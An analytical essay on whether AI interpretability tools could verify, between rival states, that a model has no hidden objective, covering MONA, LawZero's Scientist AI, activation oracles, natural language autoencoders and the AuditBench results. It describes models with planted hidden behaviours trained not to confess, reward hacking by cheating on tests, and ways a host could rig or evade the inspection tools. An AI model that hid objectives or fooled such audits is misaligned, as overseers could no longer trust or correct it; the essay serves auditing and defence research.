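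Farquhar and colleagues state precisely how MONA's performance depends on the overseer. Suppose approval equals the total reward that an expert would be expected to collect from the next step onwards. If the expert is perfect, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If not, it does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. It would struggle to find a strategy whose value the expert can't see. Their example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human players.

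Developers of AI agents, by contrast, are trying to train them on long-term results. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a major bottleneck in training agents for long tasks, which is working out how much each action contributed to the final result, and proposes a way to do it in hindsight. An inspector who insists on myopic training has to do without such advances.

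Whether that is worthwhile depends on a risk that the earlier formula for effective detection left out. Let s be the chance that a tool nobody has rigged still deceives of its own accord, and suppose that it then never reports a violation. The formula becomes

effective detection = (1 − r) × (1 − s) × d.

If myopic training cut s from 10% to 2% for the broad tool in the earlier example (d = 0.90), it would improve effective detection as long as d stayed above 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.83. This threshold doesn't depend on r, since myopic training doesn't change the risk of rigging. But B can count on the lower s only if it has seen good evidence of how A trained the tool. Without that evidence, B would be accepting a weaker tool based only on A's claim about its training.

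## Can an interpreter be built without goals, and would a rival believe it?

Short-sighted training limits what a system can gain while it learns, but the finished interpreter may still have goals. A more ambitious approach is to build an interpreter without any. People who study AI risk have argued since at least 2012 about whether a capable system can lack goals, and a research group in Montreal is now trying to build such a system.

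### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI without goals in a 2012 critique, which another writer reposted in part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. The program has no goal that depends on the driver following its advice, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone.

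*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. An interpreter fits the definition of a tool because it scores hypotheses about A's model and leaves B to decide what to do about them.

The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. People want directions only as a means of getting somewhere. A human who approves each decision also slows the system down. If approval takes half the total time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, so firms have a strong incentive to remove the human.

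The other reason is that a system gets better at finding things out when it can choose what to look at, much as B could find a secret number with far fewer questions by basing each one on the last answer. Gwern points to AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level only after playing against itself. An agent can always restrict itself to giving information, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

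The economic argument is weak for inspections, because two governments can agree to ban agents and accept the delay. The argument about finding things out is harder to answer, but much of the agency Gwern describes goes into building a system, for example in choosing its training data, and that work could end before the inspection begins. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers another reply. As Gwern summarises it, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. His subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, suggests how this could happen, with a wide enough range of specialised services doing the work people expect of one general agent. Reading one model to answer one agreed question would be a natural service of this kind.

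A system can also learn to behave like an agent without ever acting, which is more troubling for an interpreter. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals and misleading one another, so a system that learns to continue that writing also learns how people do these things.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

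Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is still building its main project, Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They want Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

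The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor, Q, towards the answer that probability theory prescribes:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D).

Here y is the statement, x is any extra information in the query, and D is the training data. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data.

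To stop the Predictor from imitating people, the designers first rewrite its training data, a step they call contextualization. They label direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts. They label everything else as a "communication act", a record of who said what, where and when. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn that many people make the claim, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. Whenever the data record that someone asserted X, training also makes the Predictor estimate whether X is true, as part of explaining why the person said it. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what people would say about it. In an inspection, the Predictor would treat A's assurance that its model is harmless only as evidence that A had said so.

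Even an accurate forecaster may have a reason to influence events. LawZero imagines a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make it happen. The remedy is consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also bars training from favouring a Predictor for the predicted consequences of its answers. This is stricter than MONA, whose overseer may approve a step because it looks useful for later. The paper also applies the rule to the choice between saved versions of the Predictor, which can let long-term rewards back into short-sighted training.

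Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps futures the prior treats as equally likely and leaves the past alone. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answers after the swap:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

In their example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. To steer the counter to +5, a Predictor would have to push it right at both −3 and +3. A Predictor that is invariant under swapping left and right can't do this, because if it pushes right at −3, it must push left at +3. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how much symmetry there is, and "B accuses A" and "B clears A" may not be mirror images in this sense.

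A Predictor that returns only numbers can't produce explanations, so Scientist AI has a second component, a generator, that proposes them in plain language. The Predictor, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the estimator in this role, then assigns each one a probability and combines the results into its final answer. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because the generator's arguments, even misleading or self-serving ones, affect the answer only if the estimator rates them as probable.

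Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the risk of a specified harm with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

### What the safety theorem proves

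Bengio and colleagues let the designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. Training begins with random weights and involves chance throughout, so it could produce many different Predictors. The theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one:

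P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities overall. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

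The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the share across all the bands is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

Their case for a small R is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, which would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

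0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Real errors aren't independent, and the theorem doesn't assume they are. An appendix makes a similar argument from geometry. Suppose there are a million possible queries, of which 1,000 matter for the harm, and a Predictor's errors point in a random direction. Then on average only 0.1% of the total squared error falls on the queries that matter, and a much larger share is extremely unlikely. The argument weakens if the harmful errors barely affect the training score.

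Their case for a small C relies on consequence invariance, which means that training receives no signal about what a Predictor's answers lead to. Training can therefore favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to.

None of this transfers easily to an inspection, where a single false "nothing found" may be enough to cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from one mistaken answer, so it doesn't reduce, say, a 1% chance of a single error. B could recover part of the benefit by having the sealed system ask hundreds of related questions and release only a combined verdict, since a false clearance would then require many consistent errors. But those errors might have a common cause. If the Predictor's training included few models like A's, it could get most of the questions wrong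 even without a goal.

The exclusions are equally awkward for an inspector. The safety argument leaves out misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes would hurt B as much as lies would. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the possibility that someone has engineered the prior or the training data, which is what B suspects A of doing.

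The paper reports no experiments. It states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy guarantees hold only as data and computation grow without limit. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the theory by training Predictors from many random starting points and searching the relevant bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales.

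### Is there a clear line between predicting and acting?

Fornasiere and colleagues give a chess engine as an example of a system with a goal and an ordinary classifier as an example of one without. But a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves for a person to read. Connecting it to a robot arm that plays the top-rated move would turn it into a chess player without changing its weights. Whether a system is an agent would then depend partly on what people do with its outputs.

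A dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about a result, so its outputs change when it expects people to react differently. A Predictor's answer should depend only on the evidence. If B stopped punishing violations, for example, the Predictor should still give the same probability that A's model has a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system around a Predictor may be an agent, but want that part to be ordinary code that people can audit. For an inspection, that code could be a single line that reports a violation whenever the probability exceeds an agreed limit.

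That answer assumes that training worked as intended. A large network might still develop an internal process that pursues a goal while giving plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They concede that a network might also have knowledge it can't express in words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, describes the resulting guarantee as a system that won't lie but may withhold knowledge.

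Withheld knowledge could badly mislead an inspector. Suppose the Predictor would put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before seeing any activations. If it fails to interpret the activations, it will still return about 10%, and B could mistake that for a reassuring result. B therefore needs to know both the estimate and how much the evidence changed it.

A non-agentic system might also need a larger network or more training to reach the same ability, and the extra scale might make unintended goals more likely, which would partly defeat the purpose of avoiding agency. Only experiments could show whether the added risk is larger than the risk removed. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, reports Bengio's view that the new design need not cost more and can be extended to capable agents. Critics doubt that the design would be so sound in practice and fear that it will arrive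 too late to matter. An inspection could tolerate some delay because the interpreter doesn't have to match the best commercial agents, but it does have to understand the models that companies and states build.

### One question, step by step

LawZero proposes the Predictor mainly as an aid to science and a guardrail for AI agents, so using it as an interpreter is an extrapolation. Suppose B wants to know whether "this model behaves differently when it believes it is unobserved".

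The two sides first have to turn this into a statement that is either true or false. They might settle on "On the agreed tasks, this model takes forbidden actions at least 10 percentage points more often when it represents the situation as unmonitored." The word "represents" is still a problem. Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so a system can only infer their probability and has no known answers to check against. If the Predictor can't determine what the word means for a neural network, its answer should become less certain.

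The sealed system then runs A's model on the tasks and records the model's activations and actions as measured facts. It records A's denial, and anything the model says about itself, as communication acts.

Suppose the measurements show a gap in behaviour. The generator might propose that the model can tell when nobody is watching, or that the apparently unmonitored tasks were simply harder. Suppose the Predictor has learned from other models that a gap of this size appears in 40% of those that have the property and 2% of those that don't. Bayes' rule then gives

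odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (0.40 / 0.02).

With a prior of 10%, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. If every innocent host denies the charge and 95% of guilty ones do too, A's denial lowers the probability only to 68%.

If the two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the Predictor gives weight to both and doesn't look for more evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues intend this because they don't want the Predictor to have any drive to resolve uncertainty by experiment. Someone else would have to think of repeating the test with tasks of equal difficulty.

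Now suppose A built the Predictor and gave it a prior of 0.1% instead of 10%. The same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, a probability of only about 2%. The calculation is correct, and the tool has no goals and conceals nothing, but it clears a model that the first version would probably have flagged.

### What a suspicious rival would need to see

Consequence invariance offers B little protection against such a bias. Bengio and colleagues explain that it guarantees neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. They also note that a Predictor satisfies the definition even if it gives the same answer to every query. An interpreter that put the chance of every violation at 1% would therefore be consequence-invariant but useless to B.

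As with short-sighted training, B would have to examine the training run, including the scoring rule and how A chose the final version. Bengio and colleagues say their requirement for consequence-invariant training is difficult to test or certify from behaviour alone.

Scientist AI has two advantages here. Its training data are fixed before training starts, so B should be able to replay the run more easily than a reinforcement learning run, though B would still have to reproduce every explanation the generator proposed during training. The design also starts from random weights instead of an existing language model. The two sides could generate those weights together, and B would not have to wonder what the interpreter had inherited from A's model, as it would with an activation oracle. But training from random weights takes a lot of compute, and the fully replayable language model described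 earlier had only 1.6 billion parameters.

As with a probe, B would still have to check the training data, because somebody decides which records count as facts and which as claims. If A could enter "independent tests found no hidden objective in this family of models" as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as true, whereas the same sentence would be only weak evidence if it were entered as a claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this distinction to weaken some attempts to poison the data, but not attacks on the process that sorts the records. A and B would probably dispute the sorting rules line by line, and they could hardly read a frontier-sized dataset to check that the software had applied them.

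The guardrail needs similar scrutiny. A would reasonably want to count disclosing its secrets as a harm, so that the system withholds any answer that might reveal them. But a broad enough definition of harm would let A's model avoid every difficult question, and B could not tell whether a withheld answer protected a secret or concealed a violation.

*AI Safety (2026)* recommends supplementing the Predictor with independent verification and partly independent controls. Rivals could do this by each training their own Predictor and having the sealed system run both. Two honest Predictors might still disagree, as the versions with priors of 10% and 0.1% did, even though they processed the evidence in the same way.

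The two sides can avoid arguing over priors by having the tool report only the strength of the evidence, which is the factor of 20 in the example. Each government can then apply that factor to its own initial suspicion. To protect A's secrets, the tool could instead report one of three agreed ranges, such as "below 1", "1 to 10" and "above 10", which would reveal at most about 1.6 bits. B would then have to trust only the two percentages behind the factor, 40% and 2%, and it could check those on models whose behaviour it already knew. A could still bias the percentages for models that resemble its own.

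## What does a narrow interpreter fail to find?

Limits on an interpreter can protect secrets and make the tool easier to check, but they may also lower d, the chance that an honest tool catches a violation. Researchers have measured parts of that loss. Some compared interpreters trained on one kind of question with interpreters trained on several. Others gave an AI agent different tools and counted how often it found a behaviour hidden in a model. They worked mostly with models altered for the experiments, and none of them had rival states in mind.

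### Training on one kind of question

An activation oracle takes in the target model's activations at placeholder positions in its prompt. If h is the oracle's own activation at one of these positions and v is an activation recorded from the target model, Karvonen and colleagues have the oracle continue its computation with

h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers. The target model supplies only a direction, which the formula rescales to the length of the oracle's own activation.

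The narrowest training used only questions about the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Karvonen and colleagues then added yes-or-no questions about texts, and finally exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after a passage. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best in ten and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Part of the gain came from variety rather than volume. A 400,000-example version of the full mixture still did better on most measures than 400,000 examples without the prediction exercises.

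How much the narrow oracles lost depended on the model and the test. On models trained to keep secrets, they matched the best earlier interpretability methods to within the margin of error, but their results varied more with the training settings. When the oracle had to work out which gender a model assumed its user to be, the best setting gave 91% and the next best 65%. In another test, the researchers taught models invented facts about fictional people, then asked the oracle for a fact such as a person's favourite food when the text contained only the name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was about 35%, and the choice of mixture made no clear difference.

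The study's better-known results on secret words and coded instructions compare the fully trained oracle with earlier interpretability tools, so they don't measure how much worse a narrowly trained oracle performs.

An oracle trained on one kind of question seems a poor choice for B. It is still a language model with billions of weights, so it isn't much easier for B to check than a broad one. It also may not find more than a far simpler tool. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave oracles extra training on particular narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. If the two sides have already agreed on the question, they may do just as well with a probe that both can recompute.

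### What broad interpreters get wrong

A broad interpreter can also fail to give useful answers. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on questions that a safety auditor might ask. Of 77 answers about models' reasoning, 49.4% were vague or generic, often so vague that no evidence could contradict them. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles tended to invent them. One oracle, which had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from activations alone, kept returning 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

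A more revealing test kept the words the same and changed the situation behind them. The researchers gave a model some puzzles with all the necessary information and others with part of it missing. They then recorded the activations for 54 neutral fragments of reasoning that fitted either version, once in each situation. The oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing information, and in 59% of cases where nothing was missing, it reported that something was.

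In a third test, a model changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for distinguishing these responses from ordinary ones was 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. That figure comes from only 20 prompts. A probe scored 0.77, but this is probably too high, because the researchers tested it on its training examples.

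The oracles' training may explain some of these failures. They are trained mostly to predict words near an activation, so they become good at reconstructing the surrounding text and can answer by paraphrasing it. Such answers don't help B, which could learn as much by having another model read the text.

An oracle is itself a language model, so its answers can also come from its own training, which covered much of the same text as the target model's. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Chinese models were hiding information about censored topics. The oracles answered yes, but their own training had covered those topics, and on some questions they revealed more when they received no activations.

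Between rivals, this could cause a false accusation. If B asks whether A's model secretly favours A's interests, the oracle might answer yes because its training data describes governments doing such things. A could fairly object that the answer was based on A's reputation rather than on the model. Jakkli and colleagues recommend routinely repeating each question without the activations. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about the target model. A linear probe has no general knowledge of this kind, but it can still respond to superficial patterns in its training examples.

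Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the poor results come from how the answers were scored. Oracles built from Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, often answer "no" regardless of the question, so their accuracy looks no better than guessing. On a similar test of whether a model was trying to please the user, the original oracle was right only half the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". An inspection tool would therefore need an agreed threshold, as a probe does, even if it could answer only yes or no.

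Bauer and colleagues also built better oracles. Their most effective change was to the training questions. They had another AI model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Together, the changes raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing earns 0. The new oracles' answers are more specific but still often made up.

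One way to filter out invented answers is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The filtered oracle therefore gave a correct answer in about 18% of all cases. A would face fewer false accusations, but B would miss more than half of the secrets that the unfiltered oracle had found.

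### Descriptions that need no question

A newer kind of interpreter describes activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

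AI developers already use these systems to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic researchers used one while training Claude Opus 4.8. It showed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how its work would be graded, although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model didn't acknowledge this reasoning in its output. A probe could have found this only if someone had thought to train one for it.

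But an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description. A description that simply repeats the original text might let the second model rebuild the activation quite well. Bazzani and Mossing trained several versions for 500 rounds, testing them along the way. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the target model's unspoken mathematical reasoning and its knowledge of when a book was written, even as the reconstructions kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

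These systems also invent details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem with a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. In a dispute, a government could have trouble using descriptions that might be wrong or might make no definite claim.

One of their tests is directly relevant to hidden objectives. The researchers showed a model multiple-choice questions in which a small black square marked the right answer, and then one in which it marked a wrong answer. When the model got that question wrong, they asked whether the square had misled it, that is, what the model would have answered without the square. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about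 what a model would do in other circumstances. They also cite a study in which predictions of how a change to the prompt would affect behaviour were no better with several tools that read activations than with the transcript alone.

If that holds more widely, it limits every interpreter that only reads. A hidden objective is largely about what a model would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, so an inspector may have to create those circumstances and observe how the model behaves.

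### Choosing from a list

Broad interpreters do much better when someone lists the possible answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that each kept one of 20 words secret. They first let the oracles answer freely, then calculated the probability that each oracle gave to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer. They ran 6,000 trials per method and oracle.

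| Target model | Free answer correct | Choice from 20 words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Almost all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle chose the right word when given the list, so it had picked up more from the activations than its free answer showed. The list also made the oracle's confidence more informative. If an auditor kept only the most confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were right.

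Here, limiting the tool's answers helps both sides. A choice from 20 words reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, far less than a sentence can, and it is more accurate than a sentence. But the list must contain the right word. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know the objective in advance and has no examples of it.

Suppose the true answer is on the list with probability c. On Gemma-2-9B, the list method would find it with probability 0.59 × c, while the free method would find it with probability 0.217 whether or not it is on the list. The list method is better if c is above 0.217 / 0.59, or about 37%. On Gemma-3-27B, where free answers were more accurate, c would have to be above 79%. These figures assume that a list of objectives would work as well as a list of 20 simple nouns, which is optimistic.

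The oracle also has to pick one of the 20 words, even if the model's secret isn't on the list or the model has no secret. An inspection would need a "none of these" option, and the two sides would have to test how often the tool chose it correctly. A host that knew the list could prepare its model for it, or choose an objective that wasn't on it.

### What an investigator adds

When nobody can write the list, B might use an investigator agent, an AI system that chooses its own tests and forms its own hypotheses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such agents' tools. It planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open language model with 70 billion parameters. For example, one copy always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise.

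Each behaviour has four versions, which makes 56 models. The researchers trained half of the models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and the other half on sample conversations in which an assistant displayed it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one of the guesses correct. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

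The three most successful tools got the target to produce text in unusual ways. One had it continue a piece of text without the usual chat formatting, another had it write the next message as if it were the user, and the third supplied the opening words of the target's reply. Each tool had a plain version, where the investigator wrote the prompts, and an assisted version, where a helper model wrote a varied batch.

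| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, assisted | 53.2% |
| Supplied opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from a fixed set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures have been revised. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported a success rate of about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the best tools.

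An investigation found that one model praised Anthropic researchers, which a tool with a fixed question could have found only if someone had suspected in advance that the user's employer mattered. The model behaved normally in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read its internals helped. But when it wrote messages as though it were the user, some of its imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as researchers from different companies and compared the replies. On two of the model's four versions, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs.

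Tools that read activations sometimes provided a useful lead. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. On one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that listed patterns in the activations raised that to 8, because the patterns included AI governance and criticism of government. An activation oracle raised it to 14. But on models with the stronger training against confession, tools that used the target's internals did worse on average than chat alone, by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

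The stronger training also made the other tools less effective. On models that had learned from conversations and then received this training, all tools together averaged a 22.2% success rate, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A state with something to hide would presumably train its model at least that carefully.

### Why useful tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by running each one on a fixed set of prompts and checking whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

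One reason was that the investigator never used the plain raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The assisted version worked better partly because the helper model generated many varied prompts, so the investigator didn't have to produce them.

Some tools distracted the investigators. Those that read results from the fixed scenarios asked the target about a third as many questions as those that only had chat, and half of the investigators with results used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering a target towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the investigators followed those false leads.

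The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. A tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The fixed scenarios show both the value and the limits of questions written in advance. They focus on situations where a model might sabotage something. With the results from these scenarios, the investigator detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it detected withholding of information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

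Every configuration in the main comparison includes an agent, so the difference between 35.5% and 58.0% shows the value of better tools, not of investigating. The benchmark measures the effect of doing without an agent only indirectly. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tests this more directly. It put the same 15 questions to every AuditBench model, with no follow-ups, and GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses.

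Before asking the questions, the researchers compared each model's weights with those of the original model. They kept only the strongest single pattern in the change to each block of weights, hoping to preserve the planted behaviour and remove the training against confession. The fixed questions then succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% with models trained on conversations. The best tool in AuditBench, used with an investigator, succeeded on 87% and 83% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models.

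The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5 is a different model from the AuditBench investigator, but it suggests that a fixed procedure can match an investigator when a model has learned a description of its own behaviour and can be made to repeat it. The procedure did badly on behaviours that appear only in particular situations. It also requires the original model, which A would have to supply and B would have to believe was genuine. *LoRAcles* describes an interpreter with a similar requirement. This interpreter reads the changes that training made to a model's weights and answers questions about them, and it currently has the best results on AuditBench.

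### Finding the symptoms but not the aim

A tool may find several odd behaviours but miss the objective that connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison and 44% for activation oracles.

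They also tried it on a model with 52 odd habits that all served one hidden aim, to get high scores from the automatic system that graded its answers in training. When asked 100 general questions about its behaviour, the model admitted to 16 of the habits but never said it was trying to please the grader. The habits can be as trivial as writing that August has 31.0 days, so a government that saw only a list of them might not guess what they had in common. The tool also has a high rate of false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models with no planted behaviour, the models often claimed behaviours from the tool's training examples.

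In an earlier exercise with a similar model, three of four human teams found this kind of hidden goal. Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Working alone, the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it had fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had developed the agent on this same challenge, so it might do worse on a new one.

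Anthropic tested two other agents in the same project. One received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for anything worrying, and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many conversations it had marked as possibly worrying.

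The tasks are too different to compare 88% directly with 13%, but the difference is in the same direction as in the results from the secret-word models. Lamerton and Roger's auditors also caught disloyal models only after learning which politician the models favoured. Knowing what to look for helps far more than most improvements to the tool. A narrow interpreter can therefore compete with a broad one when the two sides can name the forbidden objective in advance, but it will find little when neither side thought to write the danger down.

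### Fitting an investigation into the budget

An investigation also conflicts with strict limits on what B may see. Each call to one of the three best tools in AuditBench returns 20 or 100 samples of text, and each sample can be up to 128 tokens long. At 17.2 bits per token, a batch of 100 can carry

100 × 128 × 17.2 ≈ 220,000 bits.

Even a batch of 20 samples could contain up to 44,000 bits, more than the 40,000 bits that the query budget in the earlier example allowed for ten years of inspections. Most of this text would reveal nothing secret, but A could not count on that if B chose the prompts.

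The two sides could instead run the investigator inside the sealed system and let only a verdict out. This would protect A's secrets as much as the same limit on a probe would. But B would have to rely on an agent that chose its own tests, without seeing which tests it ran, which leads it ignored or why it stopped.

These agents' guesses would also be hard to turn into a bare verdict. In AuditBench, an agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was correct, and the judge already knew the answer. In a real inspection nobody would know it, and an agent that has to make ten guesses will make ten about an innocent model too. Sheshadri and colleagues found it much easier to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis than to think of the right hypothesis. Ten guesses could therefore be very useful to B if it had a trustworthy way to test each one.

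## Can a powerful untrusted interpreter hand its findings to a small trusted checker?

Mathematicians now accept long proofs from AI systems they have no particular reason to trust, because finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. The AI can use any search method, as long as it writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where a program called the kernel checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, stress that the kernel is small and trusted while the proofs it checks are not. An inspection could divide the work the same way. A powerful interpreter would search A's model for hidden objectives, and a simple tool that both sides understand would test its findings.

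### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They checked that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that every step was valid. Only the first check takes mathematical judgement, and the statement is short: apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input where the zeta function is zero has real part ½. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version.

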